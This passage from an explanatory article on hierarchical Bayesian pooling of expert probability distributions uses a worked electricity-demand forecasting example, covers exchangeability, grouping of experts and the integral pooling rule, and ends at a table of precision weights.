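# Pooling experts' probability distributions with a hierarchical Bayesian model

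## The problem of combining several probability distributions

Hierarchical Bayesian pooling is a statistical method for combining several probability distributions into one shared belief. It applies when several experts, studies or forecasting models have each described an unknown quantity with a distribution, which assigns probabilities to a range of possible values, rather than just a best guess. The method treats the quantities behind those distributions as members of a single population, estimates the population's distribution, and uses that estimate to revise each of the original distributions. It is most closely related to meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies in medicine and other fields.

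We use an invented example throughout. Five analysts, each covering a different region, forecast next year's percentage growth in electricity demand. Each gives a normal distribution, or bell curve, defined by its mean, which marks the centre, and its standard deviation, which measures the width. About 95% of the probability lies within two standard deviations of the mean.

| Analyst | Mean | Standard deviation | Range holding about 95% of the probability |
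|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 to 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0 to 8 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 3 to 7 |
| E | 10 | 3 | 4 to 16 |

E expects far faster growth than anyone else and is also the least certain. A planner at the national grid company receives all five forecasts and wants to know what growth is typical of a region, and whether the forecast for any one region should change given the other four. The decision maker is the person whose belief the pooled distribution represents, here the planner. Anyone or anything that supplies a distribution is a source. There are $J$ sources, here five, and source $j$ supplies the input distribution $\pi_j$, with mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$.

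### Densities and Bayes' rule

A probability density is a curve drawn over the possible values of a quantity. The area under the curve between two values is the probability that the quantity lies between them, and the total area is one. The five analysts' bell curves are densities.

Suppose analyst A wants to learn the growth rate $\theta$ of region A and has some data $y$, perhaps the last few months of meter readings. Before looking at the readings A has some idea of which growth rates are plausible, and the density $p(\theta)$ that expresses this idea is the prior. The likelihood $p(y\mid\theta)$ is the probability of seeing exactly these readings if the growth rate were $\theta$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the density that expresses A's belief after seeing the data:

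$$p(\theta\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y)}.$$

The denominator does not depend on $\theta$ and only rescales the curve to have an area of one, so statisticians often drop it and write that the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

An input distribution can be a posterior of this kind, but it need not come from a formal analysis. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods for questioning a specialist in a structured way and converting the answers into a distribution. Most of what follows applies however the distribution was obtained.

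### What the average of the means leaves out

The quickest way to combine the five forecasts is to average their means, which gives 4.8. This ignores the standard deviations, so E's mean of 10 gets the same weight as D's mean of 5, although E's standard deviation is three times as large. The average would still be 4.8 if E had reported a standard deviation of 0.5.

The average also comes without a measure of its uncertainty. An estimate based on the scatter of the five means, whose sample variance (the squared standard deviation) is 9.7, would combine real differences in regional growth with the analysts' forecast errors. The analysts' stated variances average 3.2, so forecast error alone would produce about a third of the observed variance even if all five regions were going to grow at the same rate. Someone who kept only the means cannot subtract the variance due to forecast error, and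 will overstate how much the regions differ.

Blomstedt, Mesquita and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses*, use a simulation to show the effect of ignoring uncertainty in the posteriors. They drew 12 parameter values, generated a time series of only ten points from each, and computed a separate posterior for each series. They then estimated the centre of the population behind the 12 parameters in several ways. One version used the full posteriors, and another, which they call naive, kept only the posterior means and treated them as exact observations. The naive version failed to account properly for the uncertainty in the posteriors, while the full version gave a wider distribution that still put reasonable probability near the true value. They judged this from plots, and repeated runs with other random numbers looked similar.

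### Linear and logarithmic pools

Two standard formulas do use the whole distributions. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) traces the term "opinion pool" to a 1961 paper by Stone. The linear pool is a weighted average of the sources' densities:

$$p_{\text{lin}}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\,\pi_j(x).$$

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean, in which the densities multiply instead of adding, and a constant $Z$ rescales the result so that its area is one:

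$$p_{\text{log}}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{j=1}^{J}\pi_j(x)^{w_j}.$$

In both, the weights $w_j$ are positive and sum to one.

With equal weights of one fifth, the linear pool of the five forecasts has mean 4.8 and standard deviation 3.3. Most of its mass lies between 1 and 6, but E's forecast adds a long, flat shoulder extending past 10. The logarithmic pool of normal densities is also normal, and here it has mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.2. Its mean is lower because a wide density like E's is nearly flat and so has little effect when the densities are multiplied.

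The gap matters for capacity planning, since the linear pool gives a probability of about 15% that growth exceeds 8%, while the logarithmic pool gives about 0.02%. The pools differ so much because 8% lies six standard deviations above A's mean. The logarithmic pool is a product, so a near-zero factor from one confident source can nearly rule out a value, whereas in the linear pool's sum it is only one small term.

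Both formulas require weights but give no method for choosing them. Both also contain a single quantity $x$, while the five analysts described five different regions. The linear pool can still naturally be read as the planner's belief about a region picked at random from the five, but the logarithmic pool makes more sense when all the sources describe the same thing. Neither formula gives a revised forecast for region A, which was half of what the planner wanted.

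### Treating the experts' statements as data

The alternative is for the decision maker to start with a prior, treat the experts' reports as data, and update by Bayes' rule. Statisticians sometimes call such a decision maker a supra-Bayesian. The hard part is specifying the likelihood. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* explains, the decision maker must form beliefs about what the experts will report, conditional on the true value of the quantity.

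For a single expert, Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved that when the expert is calibrated (roughly, when the stated probabilities are accurate), the decision maker should multiply their own prior density by the expert's density and rescale. Suppose the planner's prior for region A, before hearing from the analyst, is normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. Multiplying two normal densities gives another normal density. Its precision, which is one divided by the variance, is the sum of the two precisions, and its mean is the average of the two means weighted by precision. The planner's precision is 0.25 and A's is 1, so the new mean is $(0.25\times4+1\times2)/1.25=2.4$, and the new standard deviation is about 0.9. The new mean is closer to A's than to the planner's because A was more certain.

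Combining several experts' distributions is harder than using one expert's, because the likelihood must also describe how their statements depend on each other. The experts' information may be independent, partly shared, or identical. If all five analysts had copied the same government projection, their agreement would be little more informative than one forecast. When the experts forecast different regions, the decision maker needs a further assumption to learn anything about region A from B's forecast.

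A hierarchical model makes that assumption explicit. It has three levels:

$$\varphi \sim \text{hyperprior}$$

$$\theta_j \sim p(\theta_j\mid\varphi),\qquad j=1,\dots,J$$

$$\pi_j:\ \text{source } j\text{'s distribution for } \theta_j$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "has the distribution". On the middle level, the local quantity $\theta_j$ is the unknown value that source $j$'s distribution describes, here next year's actual growth in region $j$. The local quantities come from one population, governed by the consensus parameter $\varphi$. The hyperprior on the top level is the decision maker's belief about $\varphi$ before any source has reported. In the normal examples, the population is a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, so the hyperprior has to cover both. The between-source spread $\tau$ measures how much actual growth differs between regions, excluding forecast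 error. Putting the regions in one population also treats them as exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change the planner's beliefs.

The third level is unusual because it holds an entire distribution from each source. In an ordinary meta-analysis, it holds a number from each source, such as a trial's estimate of a drug's effect, together with a standard error. Blomstedt and colleagues show that pooling the posteriors gives the same result as a standard meta-analysis of the estimates in the simplest case, where every source worked with normal data and began from a flat prior, one that favours no value over another.

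The value of $\tau$ determines how much the sources influence one another. At one extreme, called no pooling, $\tau$ is very large and the regions have essentially nothing in common. B's forecast then carries no information about region A, and the five input distributions stay as the analysts gave them.

If $\tau$ is zero, which is called complete pooling, all five regions must grow at the same rate, and each analyst has given a separate estimate of it. Blomstedt and colleagues show that the pooled density is then the product of all the input densities and the prior. With a flat prior, the five forecasts give a normal distribution with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 0.55. The logarithmic pool has the same mean but is more than twice as wide, because it raises each density to the power one fifth. About 95% of the probability under complete pooling falls between 2.5 and 4.7, which excludes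 the central forecasts of A, D and E.

That answer would be reasonable if the analysts had all been forecasting one national figure from independent evidence, but it is far too confident for five separate regions. In the simulation with 12 time series, where the true parameters did differ, complete pooling gave a heavily biased and overconfident result. In a hierarchical model, the distributions and the hyperprior determine where the answer falls between the extremes.

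### Where the method came from

The problem is older than the hierarchical solution. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, described a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, consults several experts, and must combine their distributions into one before starting a formal Bayesian analysis. The paper compared mathematical formulas for doing this with procedures that rely on feedback and group discussion.

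Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, then set out the first theory of the problem that was fully consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. It included a way for decision makers to encode what they know about an expert. Morris (1977) added the multiplication rule and proved that a decision maker can combine a panel's judgements into one composite function, then process it as if it came from a single calibrated expert.

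Lindley (1983), in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, considered several people who each report a mean and a standard deviation for the same uncertain quantity. The usual method was least squares, which rests on normal distributions. Lindley argued for t-distributions instead, which look like bell curves with thicker tails and so make a value far from the rest, like E's 10, less surprising. By 1986 there was enough work of this kind for Genest and Zidek to publish *Combining Probability Distributions*, a taxonomy of the solutions with a long annotated bibliography.

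The hierarchical approach began with a question about hospital staffing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has to decide how many doctors each of its medical centers needs. The Institute of Medicine's *Physician Staffing for the VA* (1991) had set out a procedure that could use statistical analysis, expert judgement, or both. *Combining Expert Judgment by Hierarchical Modeling* (Lipscomb, Parmigiani and Hasselblad, 1998) addressed the expert judgement part. It modelled the number of physicians a center would need to handle its daily internal medicine workload, given its mix of services.

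Lipscomb and colleagues took the supra-Bayesian approach mainly to estimate the uncertainty in the panel's answer. An administrator could make a firm hiring plan if the panel's answer were 12 physicians, give or take one, but would have reason to collect more evidence first if the plausible range were 7 to 17. A hierarchical model suited the problem because the experts had worked at different VA medical centers, and part of their disagreement came from those different baselines. The model has a separate level for this variation between experts. Hierarchical models were already well established by then, but Lipscomb and colleagues presented their use for combining expert judgement as new.

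Later work extended the idea to more complicated structures. In *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation* (2012), Albert, Donnet and colleagues separated variation between experts from variation within each expert's answers. Their applications included how mice respond to doses of the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* and, with three levels of variation, how long doctoral students take to submit their theses.

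Meanwhile, statisticians working on meta-analysis were coming to the same model. Dutta, Blomstedt and Kaski (2016), in *Bayesian inference in hierarchical models by combining independent posteriors*, introduced the name "meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses" for fitting a hierarchical model to posteriors that separate studies had already computed. Blomstedt and colleagues developed this into a general framework in 2019. They did so because meta-analysts often have no access to the original data, or cannot practically rerun every analysis inside one large model, but may still have the posteriors. They applied the framework to tuberculosis outbreaks in San Francisco, Estonia, London and the Netherlands, using an epidemic model whose likelihood cannot be written as a formula, which made conventional meta-analysis infeasible. They knew of no earlier meta-analysis that took posteriors as its input,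 although Lindley's experts had supplied a mean and a standard deviation as early as 1983.

Practitioners have mostly used simpler methods. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, observe that earlier Bayesian methods of this kind had seen little use, "if at all", while pooling formulas and consensus meetings were common. They built a hierarchical model into the probabilistic Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements, read one another's reasons and then revise. They tried it on erosion in embankment dams and on pump failures at a water pumping station, using the experts' written reasons to help decide which experts to group together in the model.

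## Deciding what the sources have in common

Before computing anything, the planner has to decide what the five distributions describe. In the example so far, each analyst has forecast a different region. But the same five means and standard deviations could have come from asking all the analysts a single question, such as how fast demand will grow nationally. A hierarchical model would process the table the same way in both cases, but its parameters would mean different things.

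### Five regions or one national figure

When the analysts cover different regions, the parameters keep their earlier meanings, so $\theta_j$ is region $j$'s actual growth, and $\mu$ and $\tau$ describe the population of regions. A year from now, meter readings will show all five growth rates. The planner can also use $\mu$ and $\tau$ to forecast growth in a sixth region that no analyst has studied.

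When all five analysts forecast national growth, there is only one true figure, $T$. The local quantities then differ because the analysts make different mistakes:

$$\theta_j = T + e_j.$$

The error $e_j$ is the part of analyst $j$'s mistake that the stated standard deviation does not cover. Suppose E relies on a model that exaggerates future sales of electric cars. E's forecast then estimates a number above $T$. E is unaware of the flaw, so the standard deviation of 3 describes E's uncertainty about that higher number. The parameter $\tau$ measures how much these unacknowledged errors vary between analysts. The planner only wants to know $T$, not the number a sixth analyst would be estimating.

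Pooling estimates $\mu$, the centre of the population of $\theta_j$, rather than $T$ itself. This centre is $T+b$, where $b$ is the average error among analysts of this kind, so the consensus equals the truth only if the errors average to zero. That is plausible when the mistakes have separate causes and some push the forecast up while others push it down. The errors won't average to zero if all the analysts feed the same overoptimistic economic projection into their models. If $b=1$, pooling would lead the planner to a figure one point too high, whether there were five analysts or five hundred.

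The planner cannot separate $T$ from $b$ using the forecasts alone, because the forecasts depend only on their sum. The planner can look for outside evidence, such as how the analysts' earlier forecasts turned out, or can allow for a shared error of unknown sign. If pooling leaves a standard deviation of 0.8 for $\mu$, and the planner treats $b$ as independent of $\mu$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, then $T$ has variance $0.64+0.36=1$ and standard deviation 1.0.

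Many panels combine the two cases. If the analysts cover different regions and each also makes their own error, $\tau^2$ is the variance between regions plus the variance of the errors, and one forecast per region is not enough to separate the two. Asking every analyst to forecast every region would help, since an analyst whose forecasts are higher than the others' in every region probably has a personal bias.

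Statisticians who use these models for expert judgement have mostly avoided calling $\varphi$ the truth. According to Wilson and colleagues, Albert and colleagues describe it as the true parameter or, "more realistically", as the parameter that represents the agreement of the experts. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, call it "the agreement of the experts given the decision maker's prior". Wilson and colleagues think of an underlying distribution that represents the whole population of experts, which the analyst learns about from the panel. They say this interpretation works best with many experts, because the decision maker's prior influences the result more when the panel is small.

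### Exchangeability

Whatever $\theta_j$ stands for, the model treats all the local quantities as draws from one population. The planner does not have to believe that anyone literally picked the regions at random. It is enough that the planner's own beliefs about them are exchangeable, which means that the joint density stays the same under every reordering $\sigma$ of the labels:

$$p(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_J)=p(\theta_{\sigma(1)},\dots,\theta_{\sigma(J)}).$$

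Before any forecast arrives, the planner must find "region A grows by 2% and region B by 5%" as plausible as "region A grows by 5% and region B by 2%".

A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connects this symmetry to the hierarchical model. Suppose a sequence of quantities is exchangeable and would remain so however many more of the same kind joined it. Then there is a parameter $\varphi$ with a prior density $q(\varphi)$ such that one's beliefs are the same as if $\varphi$ came first, from $q$, and each $\theta_j$ then came independently from a common distribution that depends on $\varphi$. Blomstedt and colleagues build their framework on this result, which in terms of densities is

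$$p(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_J)=\int\prod_{j=1}^{J}p(\theta_j\mid\varphi)\;q(\varphi)\,d\varphi.$$

The right-hand side contains the top two levels of the hierarchical model, so a planner who accepts exchangeability has accepted some model of this form. The theorem does not determine the shape of the population or the hyperprior.

The local quantities are independent only once $\varphi$ is known. Until then, learning about one region changes the planner's belief about $\varphi$, and therefore about every other region. If the hyperprior gives $\mu$ a standard deviation of 2 and $\tau$ is 1, the growth rates of any two regions have a correlation of $4/(4+1)=0.8$.

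Quantities can be exchangeable without being alike, as an exercise in the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* shows. A reader sees the divorce rates of seven out of eight American states and has to predict the eighth. The reader knows that the eight states include Utah, whose rate is probably very low, and Nevada, whose rate is probably very high, but not which rate belongs to which state. Swapping two of the rates therefore doesn't change the probability the reader assigns to them. *BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6*, an online solution, uses an exchangeable prior that also takes into account how unusual Utah is likely to be. Someone who knew that the missing state was Nevada would no longer have exchangeable beliefs, although the eight rates would be the same.

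The example also shows why the theorem needs a sequence that could be extended indefinitely. Exactly one of the eight states is Nevada, so a very high rate in one position makes a very high rate elsewhere less likely. De Finetti's formula cannot produce this dependence, because draws from a shared population are never negatively correlated. The formula suits the planner's five regions if they are a few out of many similar ones, but less so if they make up the whole country and one of them is sure to get a giant aluminium smelter.

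People have long confused "exchangeable" with "identical". Gelman (2022), in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, recalls that the statistician Oscar Kempthorne asked in 1972 whether an exchangeable prior for schools was "practically realistic", given records showing that schools differ widely. Gelman agrees that knowledge about schools matters, but includes it in the model, where previous school records can serve as a predictor. Exchangeability then has to hold only for the differences that the predictor does not explain. If some of the quantities are similar to one another and others are very different, a mixture of several populations may fit better than a single population.

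One reader of Gelman's post treated every randomized trial in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of medical evidence, as exchangeable, and described this as a choice about which information to use. If we know only that a trial is in the database, we have no reason to distinguish it from the others. Once we learn that it is a phase 2 trial, we should compare it with the other phase 2 trials.

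Another reader saw a drawback in assuming exchangeability, because it means deciding in advance to ignore any pattern in the order of the data. The example was two strings of 24 digits, each with twelve ones and twelve zeros. One is jumbled, and the other has three zeros, then twelve ones, then nine zeros. An exchangeable model must make the same prediction for the next digit in both. The planner's table also has a pattern, because the means rise steadily from A to E. If someone sorted the rows by size, the pattern is meaningless, but if the letters run from north to south, the planner should probably include latitude in the model. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that leaving out a known predictor amounts to setting its effect to exactly zero, which is almost never right, but that without any predictor there is no alternative to exchangeability.

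Exchangeability can hold even if some sources are better than others. In the regional case, it concerns the growth rates, and the standard deviations of the input distributions already allow E to be less certain than A. In the national case, it concerns the analysts' errors, which are exchangeable even if the planner is convinced that one of the five analysts is hopeless, as long as the planner has no idea which one.

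### Known differences and groups of experts

The symmetry no longer holds once the planner knows of a relevant difference between the analysts. If D has forecast national demand accurately for ten years and E started last month, a large error is more plausible for E than for D, so swapping their labels would change the planner's beliefs. The planner can then give the two errors different spreads, or use each analyst's past performance to correct their distribution before pooling.

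Dependence between particular experts also breaks the symmetry. Suppose A, B and C trained at the same institute and all use its model of household demand. If A's estimate is too high, B's and C's probably are too, while D's may not be. Wilson and colleagues regard such dependence as normal, because formal procedures for questioning experts give them all the same quantitative evidence beforehand, and earlier studies had found strong correlations between experts' judgements.

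Numbers make the problem worse. If the institute sends eight analysts and a rival school sends two, a model that treats all ten as exchangeable lets the institute's method dominate, and the result depends on who received invitations. The usual repair is to assume exchangeability twice. Experts are exchangeable within their group, and the groups are exchangeable with one another. For expert $i$ in group $g$, the model gains a level:

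$$\varphi\sim\text{hyperprior},\qquad \varphi_g\sim p(\varphi_g\mid\varphi),\qquad \theta_{gi}\sim p(\theta_{gi}\mid\varphi_g).$$

In a normal version of the model, the group centres vary around $\mu$ with variance $\tau_B^2$, and the experts vary around their group's centre with variance $\tau_W^2$. Given $\mu$, the local quantities of two experts from the same group have correlation $\tau_B^2/(\tau_B^2+\tau_W^2)$, and those of experts from different groups are uncorrelated. An extra expert in a large group therefore adds less information than an expert from a new group, so the grouping affects how narrow the pooled belief can become. If each expert is in a separate group, the middle level is redundant.

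Hartley and French take this structure from Albert and colleagues, who advise grouping experts with similar backgrounds or schools of thought. Albert and colleagues' two applications were difficult in different ways.

The first problem, in food safety, was to model how the probability of a response in mice rises with the dose of *Listeria* they receive. The model used probit regression, which passes a function of the dose through the cumulative normal curve to get a probability. Few people have useful intuitions about the coefficients of such a curve, so experts answer questions about more intuitive quantities and the analyst works back to the coefficients. Eliciting the regression indirectly in this way made the mathematics complicated, although the model had only two levels of variation. The second problem, thesis submission times, had a third level but a much simpler distribution, the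 log-normal, in which the logarithm of the time is normally distributed.

### Ten opinions on a pump failure

Wilson and colleagues give a small example in which grouping changes the answer. It comes from the UK's Climate Resilience Demonstrator, a project on how flooding affects energy, water and telecoms networks. At a workshop, experts gave their probabilities that a pump in a water pumping station would fail during a flash flood and explained their reasons. The published numbers are synthetic but based on the real exercise.

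For an event that either happens or not, a single probability is a complete distribution, because an expert who gives the pump a 0.44 probability of failing also gives it a 0.56 probability of surviving. Experts could instead estimate the proportion of many exchangeable floods in which the pump would fail, and state their uncertainty about it. But a one-off event may have no sensible collection of similar occasions, even hypothetically, so Wilson and colleagues use the single probabilities.

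The ten experts were divided into two groups based on their written reasons. The eight in the larger group gave probabilities of 0.33, 0.35, 0.39, 0.41, 0.41, 0.44, 0.48 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.41. The two in the smaller group gave 0.09 and 0.11. The mean of all ten is 0.35.

The hierarchical model uses beta distributions, which live between zero and one. For a single event, with $p_{gi}$ the probability from expert $i$ in group $g$, the two stages are

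$$p_{gi}\sim\text{Beta}\big(n_W\,p_g,\;n_W(1-p_g)\big),$$

$$p_g\sim\text{Beta}\big(n_B\,p,\;n_B(1-p)\big).$$

Each expert's probability varies around the group's probability $p_g$, and each group's probability varies around $p$, which serves as the consensus parameter. The model assumes that the experts' probabilities centre on the true one, so a bias shared by the whole panel would carry over directly into the result. $n_W$ and $n_B$ work like sample sizes, and larger values mean closer agreement within and between groups, respectively. For example, the variance of an expert's probability within a group is $p_g(1-p_g)/(n_W+1)$. Wilson and colleagues gave both numbers gamma priors with a mean of 10 and updated them using the experts' opinions.

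The resulting estimate of $p$ was 0.30. Any weighted average of the two group means can be described by the share that goes to the larger group:

| Method | Share of the larger group | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each expert | 80% | 0.35 |
| Hierarchical model with two groups | about 64% | 0.30 |
| Equal weight for each group | 50% | 0.26 |

Wilson and colleagues explain the drop from 0.35 to 0.30 by the correlation between experts in the same group, which makes the two groups' weights more equal. The model's result stays above 0.26 because two opinions are weak evidence about the smaller group's underlying probability. With $n_W=10$, a group whose probability was 0.16 could easily contain two experts who give about 0.10. If the two group probabilities were known to be exactly 0.41 and 0.10, the model with $n_B=10$ and a uniform prior on $p$ would give 0.26.

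An $n_W$ of 10 implies that probabilities in the larger group should have a standard deviation of about 0.15. The eight opinions have one of about 0.06, which would fit an $n_W$ above 70, but the gamma prior on $n_W$ has a standard deviation of only 2.2 and keeps it near 10. With a looser prior, the model would treat the experts in each group as closer to unanimous, and the answer would probably move toward 0.26.

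Wilson and colleagues also varied the prior means of $n_W$ and $n_B$ together from 1 to 100, and the prior mean of $p$ from 0.05 to 0.5. The reconciled probability stayed fairly close to the decision maker's prior belief when the sample sizes were small, but was nearly the same for every prior on $p$ when they were large.

Because the numbers are synthetic, no real pump failure data can show whether 0.30 is better than 0.35. The choice depends on why the eight experts agree. If they all took their reasoning from one engineering manual, their agreement is close to a single piece of evidence, and the grouped model is right to discount it. If they reached the same conclusion separately, agreement among eight of the ten experts counts in favour of that conclusion, and the model discounts it too much. The grouped model gives each expert in the smaller group about 18% of the influence and each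 expert in the larger group only 8%.

### Ways of forming the groups

Since the grouping can change the answer this much, the analyst needs a defensible way to choose it. The simplest way is to group experts by professional background. Wilson and colleagues did this for eleven experts on erosion in embankment dams, dividing them into seven engineering consultants, two working utility engineers and two academics. Judgements were somewhat more alike within groups, particularly for the two academics. But a job title is only a rough guide to how someone reasons. Two consultants may use different methods, and a consultant and an academic may have learned theirs from the same teacher. Hartley and French criticise Albert and colleagues for giving no explicit way to find the groups, which is a problem whenever the assignment is not obvious or several seem reasonable.

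Written reasons are closer to what the analyst wants to know, since they show which experts used the same argument. The probabilistic Delphi method routinely produces them, but elsewhere they may not exist. Wilson and colleagues had none for the dam study, so they used the experts' backgrounds instead. Sorting free text into groups also takes judgement. An analyst who has already seen the probabilities may unconsciously sort by the numbers, making the groups look more distinct than the arguments are.

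Hartley and French group the experts with a clustering algorithm, based on calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. They rescale the experts' middle estimates on each question to run from zero to one. With ten questions, each expert is then a point in ten-dimensional space. Every expert starts as a separate cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left, measuring the distance between clusters by their farthest members. The analyst picks one stage of the merging as the grouping, by eye or with software, and checks it against plots that compress the ten dimensions into two or three. The decision maker can still change the groups if there is strong disagreement or further knowledge to include.

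Hartley and French applied this to a study of child health insurance in Arkansas with four experts and ten calibration questions. Experts 2 and 3 formed one group, and experts 1 and 4 were each alone in a group. On one question, about how often adolescents would go for preventive check-ups in 2020, expert 1 was confident that the rate would be above 30, while the other three had medians of around 20. Being alone in a group increased expert 1's influence on the pooled distribution, even though expert 1 had done worst on the calibration questions, with 80% of the true answers falling outside the stated 90% intervals. The grouping did not reduce expert 1's influence for this poor record, because Hartley and French deal with overconfidence in a separate step, by widening the expert's distribution.

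The opposite happened in their second study, in which 14 experts assessed the risk that chronic wasting disease spreads from deer to humans. The algorithm put three experts in groups of their own and the rest in a group of six and a group of five. Expert 12, who gave an extremely low estimate on one question about wild and farmed deer, was in the group of six and so lost influence. If the five groups had equal weight, and so did the members within each group, expert 12's weight would be one thirtieth instead of one fourteenth.

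Clustering has several weaknesses. It assumes that experts who answer the calibration questions alike will also think alike about the real question, which fails if the two sets of questions are very different. With few experts and many questions, the points are far apart and the clusters are uncertain. In the deer study, the two larger groups overlapped on the first two compressed dimensions, which accounted for about 54% of the variation, and separated only on the third, which accounted for about 15%. Accurate experts may also be grouped together simply because they all gave nearly correct answers, and the model will then give them less weight for agreeing. Hartley and French criticise their own procedure for using the calibration data twice, once to form the groups and once to correct for overconfidence.

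With a Dirichlet process mixture, the analyst does not have to fix the groups, or even their number, in advance. The prior works as if experts joined one at a time. After $n$ experts have joined, the next one starts a new group with probability $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$, and otherwise joins an existing group with probability proportional to its size. A larger value of the tuning parameter $\alpha$ makes new groups more likely. With $\alpha=1$ and ten experts, the expected number of groups under the prior is about three. The experts' answers then change the probability of each possible grouping, and the pooled result averages over the groupings, weighted by these updated probabilities.

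Hartley and French tried adding the clustering to their main model on the Arkansas study, so that the computer re-estimated the groups at every step. The pooled distributions were extremely similar to those from the separate clustering, but the computation took about ten times as long. For most panels they recommend clustering first, as a separate step, because the larger model has many more parameters, needs more data and may give distributions too wide to be useful.

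*Getting the Right Mix of Experts* uses the Dirichlet process differently, as the population the experts' parameters come from. Several experts can then share the same parameters, and the pooled distribution can have more than one peak. Hartley and French's pooled distributions had a single peak for every question in the deer study, and they see this as bringing out what the experts agree on. When a panel has split into two camps, that peak may fall on a value that neither camp considers likely. In the pump example, no expert gave a probability between 0.11 and 0.33, but the grouped model's answer was 0.30.

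## Computing the pooled belief when each distribution is an uncertain observation

The planner now needs a belief about the centre of the population of regions. If next year's meter readings were available, this would be an ordinary statistical problem. The forecasts are like uncertain readings, so Blomstedt and colleagues start from the problem with exact readings and change one term to account for the uncertainty.

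### From exact values to distributions

Suppose the planner knows that region $j$ grew by exactly $t_j$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$q(\varphi\mid t_1,\dots,t_J)\;\propto\;q(\varphi)\prod_{j=1}^{J}p(t_j\mid\varphi).$$

Each region contributes one factor, the probability density of growth $t_j$ if the consensus parameter were $\varphi$. The factors multiply because the regions are independent once $\varphi$ is known.

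Suppose the planner knows only that a region grew by either 2% or 4%, with equal probability, and wants to compare $\mu=3$ with $\mu=6$ when $\tau=2$. Under $\mu=3$, both growth rates have a density of 0.176. Under $\mu=6$, the density is 0.027 for 2% and 0.121 for 4%, which averages 0.074. This uncertain observation therefore favours $\mu=3$ by a factor of 0.176/0.074, or about 2.4. An exact observation of 2% would have favoured it by a factor of 6.5, and one of 4% by a factor of only 1.5.

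A forecast spreads its probability over a continuous range, so the average becomes an integral. Putting it in place of the exact factor gives the rule of Blomstedt and colleagues:

$$q^*(\varphi)\;\propto\;q(\varphi)\prod_{j=1}^{J}\int p(\theta_j\mid\varphi)\,\pi_j(\theta_j)\,d\theta_j.$$

The same formula follows from ordinary probability theory if source $j$'s distribution is treated as data that depends on $\theta_j$. The probability of receiving $\pi_j$ given $\varphi$ is then the probability of receiving it at each possible $\theta_j$, averaged over the population distribution of $\theta_j$. Blomstedt and colleagues assume that the probability of receiving $\pi_j$ at a given $\theta_j$ is proportional to $\pi_j(\theta_j)$, which makes the two calculations identical. This assumption can fail if the source's distribution includes a strong prior of its own.

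The rule behaves sensibly for two extreme inputs. If a source puts all its probability on one value $t_j$, the integral reduces to $p(t_j\mid\varphi)$, and the result is ordinary Bayes. If a source's density is flat, it comes out of the integral as a constant and the rest integrates to one for every $\varphi$, so the source has no effect on the result. A density that is flat over the whole number line has infinite area, so it is best treated as the limit of wider and wider forecasts. A uniform forecast between 0 and 10 is not flat in this sense, because it rules out everything outside that range.

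### Ten yes-or-no answers

Blomstedt and colleagues illustrate the rule with quantities that can only be 0 or 1. In the planner's terms, let $\theta_j$ be 1 if region $j$ breaks its record for peak demand, and let $\varphi$ be the share of regions in the population that do. The prior on $\varphi$ is Beta(2,2), a low hump centred on one half. Ten sources each give the same probability $p$ that their own region will break its record. Each then contributes the factor

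$$\varphi\,p+(1-\varphi)(1-p).$$

The prior and the ten factors give these means for $\varphi$:

| Probability each source gives to "yes" | Updated mean of $\varphi$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.86 |

At $p=0.5$ the factor is one half for every $\varphi$, so the result is the prior. At $p=1$ the ten answers are exact, and the result is the usual Beta(12,2). Values of $p$ below one half give the mirror image.

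The value at 0.8 is reasonable, even though it is higher than the updated mean of 10/14, or 0.71, that we would get if eight of the ten regions had definitely broken their records and two had not. If a fifth of the regions were going to miss their records, some sources would probably have found evidence of it and leaned toward "no", but all ten lean toward "yes". Ten answers of 80% therefore suggest that nearly all the regions are heading for a record, and that each source has been a little too cautious about its own region.

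### Normal forecasts

With normal distributions, the integral has a simple solution. Analyst $j$'s mean $m_j$ can differ from $\mu$ for two reasons. The region may differ from the centre of the population, with variance $\tau^2$, and the forecast may miss the region's actual growth, with variance $s_j^2$. The two are independent, so their variances add:

$$\int N(\theta_j\mid\mu,\tau^2)\,N(\theta_j\mid m_j,s_j^2)\,d\theta_j=N(m_j\mid\mu,\;s_j^2+\tau^2).$$

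Here $N(x\mid a,b)$ is the normal density at $x$ with mean $a$ and variance $b$. With a flat prior on $\mu$, multiplying the factors gives another normal density, in which each source has a weight equal to its precision:

$$w_j=\frac{1}{s_j^2+\tau^2},\qquad \hat\mu=\frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad \text{standard deviation of }\mu=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j}}.$$

In practice $\tau$ is unknown and needs a prior. With $\tau=2$, the five forecasts get these weights:

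| Analyst | Mean | $s_j^2+\tau^2$ | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.200 | 24.9% |
| B | 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.200 | 24.9% |
| C | 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0.125 | 15.6% |
| D | 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.200 | 24.9% |
| E | 10 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 0.077 | 9.6% |

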